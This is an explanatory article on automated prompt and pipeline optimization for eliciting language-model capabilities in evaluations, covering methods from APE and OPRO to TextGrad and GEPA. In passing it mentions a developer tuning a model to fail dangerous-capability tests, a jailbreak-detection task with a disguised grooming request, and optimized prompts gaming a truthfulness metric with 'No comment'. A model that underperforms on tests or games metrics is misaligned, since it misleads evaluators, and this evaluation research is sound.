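# Automated Prompt and Pipeline Optimization for Capability Elicitation

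## Prompts, pipelines and the score being maximized

Automated prompt optimization uses a search procedure to find the prompt with which a language model scores highest on a set of tasks. The search changes only the prompt (the model's input text) or the program that strings several prompts together. The model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Software developers use the method to improve their applications, and evaluators use it for elicitation, which means getting a model to show in a test what it can do. The model under test is called the target model.

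### A score belongs to a model and a prompt together

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and public leaderboards usually run every model on it with the same prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores depend on that prompt. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, using HELM's standard prompt and four alternatives. One of the benchmarks, MedCalc-Bench, asks for a clinical value computed from a patient's notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 21.0% of these right with the standard prompt and 35.3% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. o3 Mini, which reasons before it answers whatever the prompt, got 34.0% with the standard prompt and at most 34.7% with the alternatives. The two models are therefore 13 points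 apart with the standard prompt but within one point of each other when each has its best prompt.

Averaged over the six models, the best prompt added about six percentage points, and the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of those changes are weak evidence. On MMLU-Pro, a test of reasoning across many subjects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini, but it had trailed by only 0.8 points, and each score had a 95% interval of about ±3 points.

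The size of the effect varies widely between studies. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. Someone choosing prompts in bad faith could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last under the default prompt. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a smaller effect. The median model's overall score moved by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Individual models still moved by up to seven places, mostly in the middle of the table, where scores are close. One prompt seems to be enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is not enough to rank models of similar strength or to find out how well any one of them can do.

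The wording of the test questions also affects the score. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rephrases benchmark problems without changing the correct answers, and counts how often a model's answer changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

### Why evaluators look for better prompts

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the prompt failed to bring it out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators, states that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one. It endorses rewriting prompts by hand or with a language model. It adds that elicitation need not always aim for the upper limit of a model's ability, since some evaluations are meant to measure ordinary use.

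Where the question is one of risk, the upper limit matters more. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave three reasons for measuring a model with some enhancement and not just as it comes:

- Someone may modify the model later, for instance after a theft or an open release.
- Even where nobody outside can touch the weights, a widely deployed model will meet many users trying many prompts and tools, and it is hard to say in advance how far they will get.
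- A developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, and active elicitation makes that trick harder.

METR also distinguished "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if, for example, a bug cuts off the end of the task description, and real if the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept and no obvious fix exists. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether failures fall cleanly into these two types.

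The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires its signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, with prompt engineering among the examples, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. That figure covers elicitation techniques in general, and AISI's list of them includes tools and repeated attempts as well as prompts.

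### What the search can change

*Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts as having two main components, an instruction and demonstrations. The instruction states the task, such as "Give the length of the journey in minutes." Demonstrations are worked examples, such as "Leaves 9:50, arrives 10:20: 30 minutes." A prompt may have several demonstrations or none. A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason before it answers, for example "Work through the problem step by step, then give the answer."

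Many systems call a model more than once. A pipeline is a program that makes one or more model calls, possibly with tools such as a search engine between them. Each call, together with its prompt, is a module. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a pipeline that answers questions requiring facts from several documents. The pipeline searches with the user's question, summarises the results, and then has a module write a second search query for whatever is still missing. If the question is about the population of a whole region and the first search returns the population of only one parish, the second query should name the region.

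The metric is the function that turns an output into a score, for example 1 if the final number matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. For code, the score may be the share of unit tests that pass; for summaries, it may be overlap with a reference text or a grade from another language model. An optimizer maximizes this score, so a faulty metric yields a prompt optimized for something other than the intended task.

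### The objective

Agrawal and colleagues give a formal statement of the problem. With the weights held fixed, it reads:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mu(\Phi(x;\,p,\theta),\,m)\,\big], \qquad \text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, or the whole set of prompts if the pipeline has several modules, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. $\Phi$ is the pipeline, which takes a task input $x$ and returns an output. The metric $\mu$ compares this output with $m$, the information needed for scoring, such as the correct answer, and returns a number between 0 and 1. $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of tasks the evaluator cares about, each weighted by how likely it is to come up, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over that distribution. A rollout is one run of the pipeline on one task, followed by scoring, and $B$ is the maximum number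 of rollouts the evaluator can run.

Nobody can solve this optimization problem exactly, because there are too many possible prompts to test. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces from which models build text) allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou et al., 2025) therefore treats every method in the field as a way to find an approximate solution. An optimizer returns the best prompt it found within its budget, and a better one may exist.

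The average is out of reach as well. The task distribution usually contains far more tasks than anyone has written down, let alone run. The evaluator therefore draws $n$ tasks and takes the mean score:

$$\hat{s}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu(\Phi(x_i;\,p,\theta),\,m_i)$$

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of this estimate is about $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, where $s$ is the true accuracy. At 70% accuracy, it is 4.6 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000. The model adds further noise because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. NAAIMES warns that some of this variation remains even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice from the output. An optimizer relies more on how candidates rank than on their absolute scores, and *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*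 (2026) studies how such noise affects that ranking.

### Training, validation and test sets

Prompt optimization uses three separate sets of tasks. The optimizer uses the training set to propose prompts, for instance by taking demonstrations from it or examining the tasks the model got wrong. It compares the candidate prompts on the validation set. The evaluator then measures the winning prompt on the test set, which is not used in the search.

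The separation matters because the search adapts to the data it uses. Ramnath and colleagues write their objective as an average over the validation set, which is what an optimizer maximizes in practice, but the evaluator wants the average over the task distribution. A prompt can do well on the validation set partly by luck, and only testing on unseen tasks will show this. NAAIMES counts tuning and reporting on the same data among the most common and damaging mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests 2–5 items for manual exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Its tuning set covers both training and validation, and it notes that absolute numbers matter more than percentages.

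The documentation of DSPy, an open-source framework for building and optimizing pipelines, recommends using 20% of the optimizer's data for training and 80% for validation, often the reverse of the split used for neural networks. A likely reason is that an optimizer can find a good instruction from a few examples but needs many to tell two good instructions apart. The documentation also advises that 30 examples can help but 300 is a better target.

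Published studies do not always use sets that large. Aali and colleagues correctly kept the leaderboard's test questions from their optimizers, but for MMLU-Pro they had only 35 training and 35 validation questions. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on 35 questions is about seven points, which is larger than the average gain they report for the best prompts.

### The search loop

Nearly all methods run the same loop of proposing candidates, running them, scoring the outputs and selecting the best. They differ in how they write new prompts and in which ones they keep. The following example is invented.

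An evaluator has 200 word problems about train journeys, each with an answer in minutes. She puts 40 in the training set, 100 in the validation set and 60 in the test set. The metric is 1 for the correct number and 0 for anything else. The search starts from a seed prompt, "Answer the question", and the target model gets 17 of the 40 training problems wrong with it. A proposer model then receives some of these failures, several of which give the answer in hours. The proposer is a language model that writes candidate prompts, and it may be the target model itself. It writes two new instructions, and the target model runs on the validation set with each of the three prompts.

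| Instruction (invented) | Correct out of 100 validation problems |
|---|---|
| A: "Answer the question." | 61 |
| B: "Work step by step, then give the answer." | 70 |
| C: "Work step by step, then give the answer in minutes." | 74 |

The optimizer keeps C. If it had budget left, it would run C on training problems, show the proposer the new failures and repeat the process. Suppose it stops here, after 340 rollouts. The evaluator runs C on the 60 test problems, and the model gets 42 right, or 70%. With the seed prompt, it gets 36 right, or 60%.

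The score to report for C is 70%. The 74% comes from the problems used to select C, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. The four-point difference is the generalization gap, though with only 60 test problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap that large.

The evidence that C is better than B is weaker than it looks in the table. Both instructions ran on the same problems, so only the problems that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose there are 14 of these, and C is right on nine and B on five. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 42% of the time. The optimizer has to pick one, and C is a reasonable choice, but the evaluator can't conclude from this result that mentioning minutes helps.

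### What access the search needs

A black-box method, such as the loop above, needs only the model's outputs and their scores, so anyone who can send the model text and read the replies can run it. White-box methods need the model's weights and gradients. The gradients give the direction in which to adjust each input number to reduce the error. An optimizer can use them to train a soft prompt, a short sequence of input vectors that need not correspond to any words, or to choose which words of an ordinary prompt to replace. Some methods fall in between, using no gradients but scoring a prompt by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Many commercial services withhold these probabilities, so an outside evaluator who can reach a model only through such a service is mostly limited to black-box search.

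Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues training and changes $\theta$. Agrawal and colleagues let both prompts and weights vary in their objective, so they can compare the two approaches on one problem. They note that reinforcement learning, a form of training driven by scores, typically takes tens of thousands of rollouts to fit a new task, and that many users cannot fine-tune the largest models. Terminology varies, and in DSPy, "optimizer" covers procedures that tune prompts, weights or both. A soft prompt is learned by gradient descent, as fine-tuned weights are, but it is part of the input and leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

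Even when the weights are fixed, some of the information in a good answer may come from the prompt rather than the model. In Agrawal and colleagues' pipeline, the prompt for the module that writes the second query grew from a one-line instruction to a page of advice about what first searches tend to miss. METR lets evaluators treat a failure as spurious, and add the missing fact to the prompt, if that fact would help on all tasks, such as today's date or how the model's tools work. If the model needs a hint that fits only one task, METR counts the failure as real.

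## Generating candidate instructions and keeping the best

The simplest optimizers use only a prompt's score to improve it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this scalar-feedback optimization and lists two methods from 2022 and 2023 as early examples. The target models of those years are long out of date, so the reported gains are mainly of historical interest. The procedures are still in use, often as baselines for newer optimizers.

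### Automatic Prompt Engineer

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which works backwards from answers to instructions:

1. A proposer model receives a few input-output pairs from the training set and has to guess the instruction behind them. From "cat, cats" and "box, boxes" it might infer "Write the plural of the word."
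2. Repeated sampling produces a pool of candidates, 50 by default.
3. The target model runs every candidate on a small part of the training set. APE drops the weak ones and tests the rest on more tasks, so that most of the budget goes to promising instructions.
4. APE scores the few survivors on the whole training set and returns the best.

Candidate instructions can be scored by the share of correct answers or by the log probability that the target model assigns to the correct answer. Log probability gives a finer signal, but in one comparison the share of correct answers agreed better with accuracy on unseen tasks.

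The main comparison used 24 short language tasks, such as forming plurals, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as the target model. APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human-written instructions. APE also matched or beat the default human prompt on 17 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a more difficult collection.

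The human instructions for the 24 tasks came from an earlier dataset, and people had checked that they were correct. That is a weaker filter than trying 50 instructions on the model and keeping the best, so the comparison reflects selection as much as the proposer's writing. An earlier method that used a model's instruction without any selection did worse than APE on every task.

Generating more candidates improved results, with diminishing returns, and APE reached human level with about 64. An iterative version, in which the proposer writes variants of the best instructions with the same meaning, helped less. It raised the average quality of the pool, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and the top instruction tended to stay the same, so Zhou and colleagues left iteration off by default. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, reuses this generate-and-select method as a control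 for more elaborate optimizers.

### Showing the proposer earlier scores

Optimization by Prompting (OPRO), from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives the proposer a record of the search so far. The record is part of a meta-prompt, which is a prompt for writing prompts. It contains the 20 best instructions found so far with their scores, three example tasks, and directions for writing a better instruction. A shortened, invented version for the train problems of the previous section could read:

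> Here are some instructions with their scores, from lowest to highest.
>
> Instruction: Answer the question. Score: 61
>
> Instruction: Work step by step, then give the answer. Score: 70
>
> This example shows where the instruction goes: [instruction] A train leaves at 9:50 and arrives at 10:20. How long is the journey? Correct answer: 30
>
> Write a new instruction that differs from all of these and scores higher.

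At each step, the proposer answers the meta-prompt eight times, writing a new instruction each time. The target model tries them on a fixed sample of training tasks, and the highest-scoring instructions go into the next meta-prompt. OPRO has no separate validation set by default, so it uses the same tasks to propose instructions and to choose among them. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, the sample had about 260 problems, so the default 200 steps can use more than 400,000 rollouts.

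Most of the gain came early. With Google's PaLM 2-L as the target model, the search started from "Let's solve the problem", which got 60.5% of the sample right. "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% at step 6. The best instruction appeared at step 107, with 80.2%. The test set gave these results:

| Instruction for PaLM 2-L | GSM8K test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| A longer step-by-step instruction that APE found for InstructGPT | 58.8 |
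| "Let's solve the problem." (seed prompt) | 60.8 |
| "Let's think step by step." (hand-written) | 71.8 |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." (OPRO) | 80.2 |

For each pairing of proposer and target, the researchers reported the instruction with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the result slightly. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error is only about one point, so this is unlikely to explain an eight-point lead. The gain was smaller with a second target model, text-bison. Its best OPRO instruction scored 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step", and the best one GPT-4 wrote for it scored only 62.7%.

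BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 of them with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the record of earlier scores matters. They had the proposer write 50 instructions at once for GSM8K, and none beat the seed prompt on the training sample. After roughly the same number of candidates, OPRO had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3% on the test set. This seems to contradict APE's finding that further rounds add little. One likely reason is that APE's later rounds only paraphrase good instructions, whereas in OPRO the proposer writes new ones after seeing how earlier attempts scored. APE's tasks were also simpler, so its first pool often contained a good instruction. In further tests on two tasks, OPRO did worse without the scores, without the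 example tasks, or with the best instructions listed first instead of last.

### Evolving a population of prompts

Cui and colleagues classify ways of writing a new prompt by how many existing prompts each starts from. APE's first round starts from none, paraphrasing starts from one, and OPRO starts from many. Evolutionary methods mostly start from one or two "parents" and maintain a population of prompts.

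EvoPrompt, which Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, describe in two versions, uses a language model to carry out the steps of a classical evolutionary algorithm. The genetic version works as follows, with invented prompts:

1. **Selection.** The algorithm draws two parents at random, favouring high scores. Prompt $i$, with score $s_i$, has probability $s_i / \sum_j s_j$ of being drawn. Suppose it draws "Work step by step and answer in minutes" and "Note both times, then subtract."
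2. **Crossover.** The proposer combines them: "Note both times, subtract step by step and answer in minutes."
3. **Mutation.** The proposer changes the wording of the result: "Write down both times, subtract carefully and give the number of minutes."
4. **Update.** After producing as many new prompts as the population holds, the algorithm scores them and keeps the best half of old and new together.

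The selection step only slightly favours higher-scoring prompts. The three train instructions in the previous section scored 61, 70 and 74, so their probabilities of being chosen as a parent are 30%, 34% and 36%. Most of the pressure towards better prompts comes from the update. Consistent with this, when Guo and colleagues chose parents without regard to score, performance fell by only 0.7 points on average over two datasets.

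The second version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm that builds new solutions from the differences between old ones. The proposer compares two prompts and rewrites only the parts that differ, on the reasoning that phrases common to two surviving prompts are probably useful. It then works the rewritten parts into the best prompt so far and crosses the result with a fourth prompt. The new prompt replaces the fourth if it scores higher. Letting the proposer rewrite everything lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 69.9% on Subj, a dataset for telling subjective from objective sentences.

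With Alpaca-7B, a small open model, as the target, the differential version averaged 77.1% over seven classification datasets, compared with 76.3% for the genetic version, 73.8% for APE and 71.1% for human-written instructions. More than half of the differential version's lead over the human instructions comes from one dataset, Subj, where the human instructions scored 49.8%, about the same as guessing between two classes.

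EvoPrompt needs reasonable starting prompts. When Yang and colleagues started it from two generic instructions on GSM8K, accuracy fell. They attribute this to EvoPrompt giving the proposer no example tasks, so the proposer can infer the task only from the old prompts. The differential evolution version did find improvements on a BIG-Bench Hard task about sports, where the starting prompts named the task. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, but their explanation is plausible.

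*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also evolves the requests that tell the proposer how to rewrite a prompt. Each member of its population has two task prompts, which the target model follows one after the other, and a mutation prompt such as "Make a variant of the prompt."

Selection is a tournament. The algorithm picks two members, runs each on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It chooses among nine kinds of mutation at random. The basic one joins the mutation prompt $M$ to the task prompt $P$ and has the model write a new task prompt:

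$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P)$$

Another first improves the mutation prompt, using a fixed request $H$ to summarise and improve it, and then applies the new version to the task prompt:

$$M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M), \qquad P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M' + P)$$

Other mutations write a fresh hint from the task description alone, or infer an instruction from a correct solution, much as APE does. After a mutation, crossover has a 10% chance of replacing the new task prompt entirely with another member's.

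A run with a population of 50 and 20 to 30 generations scores roughly 100,000 to 150,000 answers. Promptbreeder's winning prompt, "SOLUTION", reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, compared with 80.2% for OPRO. At about 80% accuracy, a score from 100 questions has a standard error of four percentage points, so chance decides many tournaments between similar prompts. A prompt that wins by luck faces new questions in the next generation, so the search can correct the mistake.

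### Searching with 30 evaluations

Developers of a chatbot may want to improve its system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every conversation. Their metric might be user satisfaction or the share of users who complete a task. Such a figure can take days to collect, and it comes as one number for the whole prompt, with no list of right and wrong answers. Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, designed ReElicit for this case. It can evaluate 30 prompts in six batches of five. The first batch consists of seed prompts, and each later batch takes five steps:

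1. **Infer features.** A language model reads the earlier prompts and their scores and suggests a few features that might explain the differences, such as how strictly a prompt fixes the answer format.
2. **Rate the prompts.** The model rates every earlier prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature. It does not see the scores at this stage, so they cannot influence the ratings.
3. **Model the scores.** ReElicit tries several sets of features and keeps the one that best predicts scores left out of the fit. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for any combination of ratings.
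4. **Choose targets.** Bayesian optimization, a method for searching with few evaluations, selects five new combinations. It favours those with a high predicted score or a high uncertainty, where a good prompt may have gone unnoticed.
5. **Write to match.** The language model writes a prompt for each target, rates it, and revises it if the ratings are too far off.

For the train problems, a target might be 0.9 for step-by-step reasoning, 0.8 for insisting on minutes and 0.2 for checking the result. The proposer would then write an instruction that stresses the first two and barely mentions checking.

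Lin and colleagues tested ReElicit on ten benchmark tasks, using accuracy as a stand-in for a slow real-world metric. Llama 3.3 70B was the proposer and Llama 3.1 8B was the target. ReElicit was best, or statistically tied for best, on all ten tasks. It matched or beat APE in 78% of runs, OPRO in 79% and Promptbreeder in 85%. The researchers had adapted these three methods to receive the same information as ReElicit.

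Many of the margins are small. On GSM8K, ReElicit averaged 83.3% and APE 83.0%. ReElicit's largest lead over APE was on Boolean expressions, where it averaged 76.8% against 71.9%. OPRO, which uses the record of past scores, did only slightly better overall than APE, which ignores it. With so few evaluations, it is hard to do much better than sampling 30 different prompts. The final scores come from the same questions that guided the search, so they are validation scores, not test scores.

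The budget counts prompts rather than rollouts, and each evaluation ran the target model on 250 or 500 questions, for a total of 7,500 to 15,000 rollouts. This total excludes ReElicit's many calls to the proposer. Performance dropped most when the researchers removed the revision in step 5 or chose the targets at random. Keeping the first set of features throughout reduced it less.

They also derived a bound on how far the chosen prompt can fall short of the best one:

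$$f(x^{*}) - f(x_t) \le \delta + 2BL\eta_t$$

Here $f$ is the true score, $x^{*}$ the best possible prompt and $x_t$ the chosen one. The first term, $\delta$, is the shortfall that remains from using features in place of the prompts. $\eta_t$ measures how far the inferred features are from ideal ones, and $B$ and $L$ limit how sharply the score can change between prompts with similar features.

The bound is useful only if similar prompts get similar scores, and they often do not. In Yang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%. Features based on meaning would hardly separate these two prompts, so $B$ and $L$ would have to be large, making the bound loose.

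### Where search by score breaks down

*Object Aligner* (2026) points out that a score shows how well a prompt does but not what to change. In the train example, a score of 61 out of 100 does not show that several of the wrong answers were in hours. Yang and colleagues filled OPRO's meta-prompt with tasks that the target model had got wrong, but this made little difference to the results. They concluded that the failed tasks alone did not give the proposer enough information about the cause. Later optimizers have the proposer write an analysis of the failed outputs.

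Truthfulness alone proved an incomplete metric when Zhou and colleagues ran APE on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from models. Some instructions reached very high truthfulness by making the model give answers such as "No comment", which are never false but give the user no information. When the metric required answers to be both true and informative, APE's best instructions produced such answers for just over 40% of questions, compared with 30% for a human-written prompt.

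Candidates also tend to resemble one another. At low temperatures, OPRO's proposer often repeated one instruction for tens of steps, and at high temperatures it tended not to use earlier attempts. In Promptbreeder's early trials, the model could not interpret the scores and copied existing prompts, so the team removed the scores and filtered out near-duplicates. OPRO did benefit from scores with models from the same family as Promptbreeder's, which suggests that the layout of the meta-prompt matters.

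Candidate prompts can differ in wording but share the same idea. In *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 161 runs in which language models designed molecules, selected nodes in networks or wrote code for graphics processors. In 78% of the runs, they found evidence that the search had narrowed to a few design ideas and stalled well short of known solutions, even where the candidates kept changing. Raising the temperature, using several models and adding web search helped little. The study did not cover prompts, but APE's iterative version may be prone to the same problem because it asks for variants that keep the original meaning.

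*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that the models that search best mostly make small improvements to existing candidates, so more variety does not always help. Small improvements work well if the search has already found a good approach, but badly if it has settled on a poor one.

Much also depends on the proposer. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, ran OPRO on GSM8K with each model as both proposer and target:

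| Model | "Let's think step by step" (%) | The same with two worked examples (%) | OPRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3 | 24.9 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 38.1 | 32.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8 | 37.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4 | 48.7 | 28.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3 | 69.7 | 76.9 |

For Llama 2 70B, OPRO selected "The correlation is present", which is not an instruction. The same words gave Llama 2 7B its best result. The wording of the meta-prompt also had a large effect. Across four versions of its directions, Llama 2 13B's final accuracy ranged from 10% to 31%. With OPRO, the evaluator doesn't have to write the prompt by hand, but someone still has to write the meta-prompt.

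Part of this failure is avoidable. If the evaluator includes a strong hand-written prompt among the starting candidates, the optimizer will replace it only with one that scores higher on the selection tasks. Sampling more candidates also helps, since Zhou and colleagues found that even small models wrote some good instructions when sampled enough times. Current models are far more capable than Llama 2, but *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* reports that smaller, cheaper models can outperform larger ones at search if they are better at steady refinement.

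## Rewriting prompts from analysed failures

People who improve a prompt by hand usually read the wrong answers, work out what caused them and change the wording to address those causes. Since 2023, several optimizers have automated this process. A language model explains why the current prompt failed, and the optimizer uses this explanation and the scores to produce the next candidate prompt.

### ProTeGi

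Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi, short for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients. The search keeps up to four prompts at a time, and each step works as follows:

1. The target model runs each prompt on a batch of 64 training examples, and ProTeGi collects the errors.
2. The proposer reads the prompt with four of the errors and gives four reasons why the prompt could have caused them. It does this for each group of four errors.
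3. For each reason, the proposer edits the prompt to fix the problem. It also writes two paraphrases of each edited prompt.
4. ProTeGi draws eight of the new prompts at random for each parent, tests them on training examples and takes the best four into the next step.

The tests in step 4 concentrate on promising prompts. At each point, ProTeGi tests the prompt with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

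where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's estimated score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of examples it has run on, $t$ counts the rounds of testing and $c$ sets how much the second term matters. That term is large for prompts with few tests, so a prompt that starts with bad luck gets another chance. With 25 tests per prompt on average, this rule reached an F1 score of 0.83 on one task, compared with 0.77 when every prompt got the same number of tests. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.)

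ProTeGi was tested on detecting hate speech, lies, sarcasm and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules), with GPT-3.5 Turbo as both target and proposer. It improved on the seed prompts by 15.3% on average and beat a version of APE by 3.9%. These figures use the best test score among the final four prompts, which inflates them. In a comparison with 12 runs per method and a small budget, ProTeGi's accuracy was five points higher than APE's on jailbreaks but only one or two points higher on the other tasks.

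The quality of the criticism varied. On the lie-detection task, the target model had wrongly accepted a senator's claim that small businesses were closing in record numbers. The proposer pointed out that the prompt ignored the speaker's possible bias, and the new prompt told the model to consider it. On the jailbreak task, the target model had missed a message asking for child grooming techniques "for my school project". The proposer criticised the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the new prompt asked whether a message was about child grooming, which is a different task. ProTeGi relies on its selection step to remove edits like this one.

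Test scores peaked after about three steps on all four tasks. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that the search had begun to overfit the training data or had got stuck.

### TextGrad

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi et al., 2024) extended the idea to programs with several steps. It is based on backpropagation, which trains neural networks by working backwards from the final error to find how each weight contributed to it. TextGrad also works backwards, but uses written criticism.

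Suppose the target model answers "0.5" to a question about a 30-minute train journey. The evaluation states that the correct answer is 30. TextGrad then makes three calls to a language model, with invented replies here:

1. It asks how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. The reply is "Give the time in minutes instead of hours."
2. It shows the model the prompt, the answer and this criticism, and asks how the prompt should change. The reply is "State the unit."
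3. It asks for a new prompt that takes the criticism into account. The reply is "Answer the question in minutes."

With $p$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $E$ for the evaluation, the second and third calls are:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial p} = \nabla_{\mathrm{LLM}}\!\left(p,\, y,\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\right), \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{LLM}\!\left(p,\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial p}\right)$$

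The notation comes from calculus, but every term is a piece of text, and $\nabla_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is a request for criticism. When one module's output feeds several later modules in a pipeline, TextGrad gathers criticism from all of them.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target and the stronger GPT-4o to write the criticism. They ran 12 steps with three training examples each, and kept a new prompt only if it scored higher on the validation set. The seed prompts already asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K, from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, and from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words, a gain of about three of the 100 test questions.

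The final prompt for GSM8K contains only general advice, such as restating the problem and checking each calculation, so GPT-4o does not seem to have added knowledge that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked.

### Why a textual gradient is only an analogy

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor. A numerical gradient is exact, and a small enough step against it will reduce the error on the examples used. Written criticism is a model's guess at the cause of an error. It may be wrong, it does not specify how large the change should be, and following it may lower the score.

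Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested how far the analogy holds. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and logic puzzles about who is lying. Three results go against it:

- Gradient descent on wrong answers should teach a model to get things wrong. When the researchers replaced the correct answers in the training feedback with incorrect ones, test accuracy did not fall significantly on any task.
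- Gradient descent that goes through 30 examples ten times should overfit them. The optimizer showed no sign of this, and its training accuracy was about the same after ten passes as after one.
- Tracing the error backwards in stages should matter. A single request to rewrite the prompt in light of the errors did about as well on two of the three tasks. The staged version was better on the logic puzzles, but only when the optimizer accepted every rewrite without validation.

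The tests used one model and could reliably detect only large effects, so the researchers may have missed some harm from wrong answers. Leaving the answers out did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles in the runs without validation. Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly picks up general advice, such as how to format an answer or when to keep trying. A proposer can often infer this advice from the tasks even if the answer key is wrong.

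One of the best prompts came from a false criticism. In these puzzles, Claude must decide whether each of three people is telling the truth. The correct answer is occasionally "unknown", but Claude gave that answer too often. In this run, a second model graded the answers and wrongly stated that one puzzle had a definite solution for all three people. The proposer concluded that all the puzzles did and wrote a prompt telling Claude never to settle for "unknown". Accuracy rose because most of Claude's "unknown" answers had been wrong. An evaluator who saw only the score could mistake this for better reasoning, although at least part of the gain came from ruling out a rare answer.

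Melcer and colleagues also tested how much validation helps. On the logic puzzles, choosing the best of five rewrites at each step clearly beat accepting every rewrite, but testing a single rewrite and rejecting it if it scored lower did not. In this setting, the main benefit came from having several candidates to choose from.

### GEPA step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written analysis with an evolving pool of candidates. Each candidate is a complete pipeline with a prompt for every module. The evaluator supplies a pipeline with seed prompts, a set of tasks, a metric and a feedback function, which returns comments along with the score. For code, the comments might be the compiler's error messages. For a pipeline that searches for documents, they might list the documents it has yet to find. Agrawal and colleagues describe the following algorithm:

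1. **Split the tasks.** One part becomes the feedback set, which supplies failures to analyse. The other becomes the selection set, which is used to compare candidates. They correspond to the training and validation sets.
2. **Score the seed.** GEPA runs the original pipeline on the whole selection set and stores its score on each task.
3. **Choose a candidate.** GEPA draws one from the pool by a rule explained below.
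4. **Choose a module.** The modules take turns.
5. **Run a minibatch.** The candidate runs on three tasks from the feedback set. GEPA records the chosen module's inputs, reasoning and outputs, and the feedback function adds scores and comments.
6. **Rewrite one prompt.** The proposer reads the module's current prompt with these records and writes a new one. The other modules keep their prompts.
7. **Test for acceptance.** The changed pipeline runs on the same three tasks. If its average score is no higher than before, GEPA discards it.
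8. **Evaluate in full.** An accepted candidate runs on the whole selection set and joins the pool.
9. **Repeat.** Steps 3 to 8 continue until the rollout budget runs out. GEPA then returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

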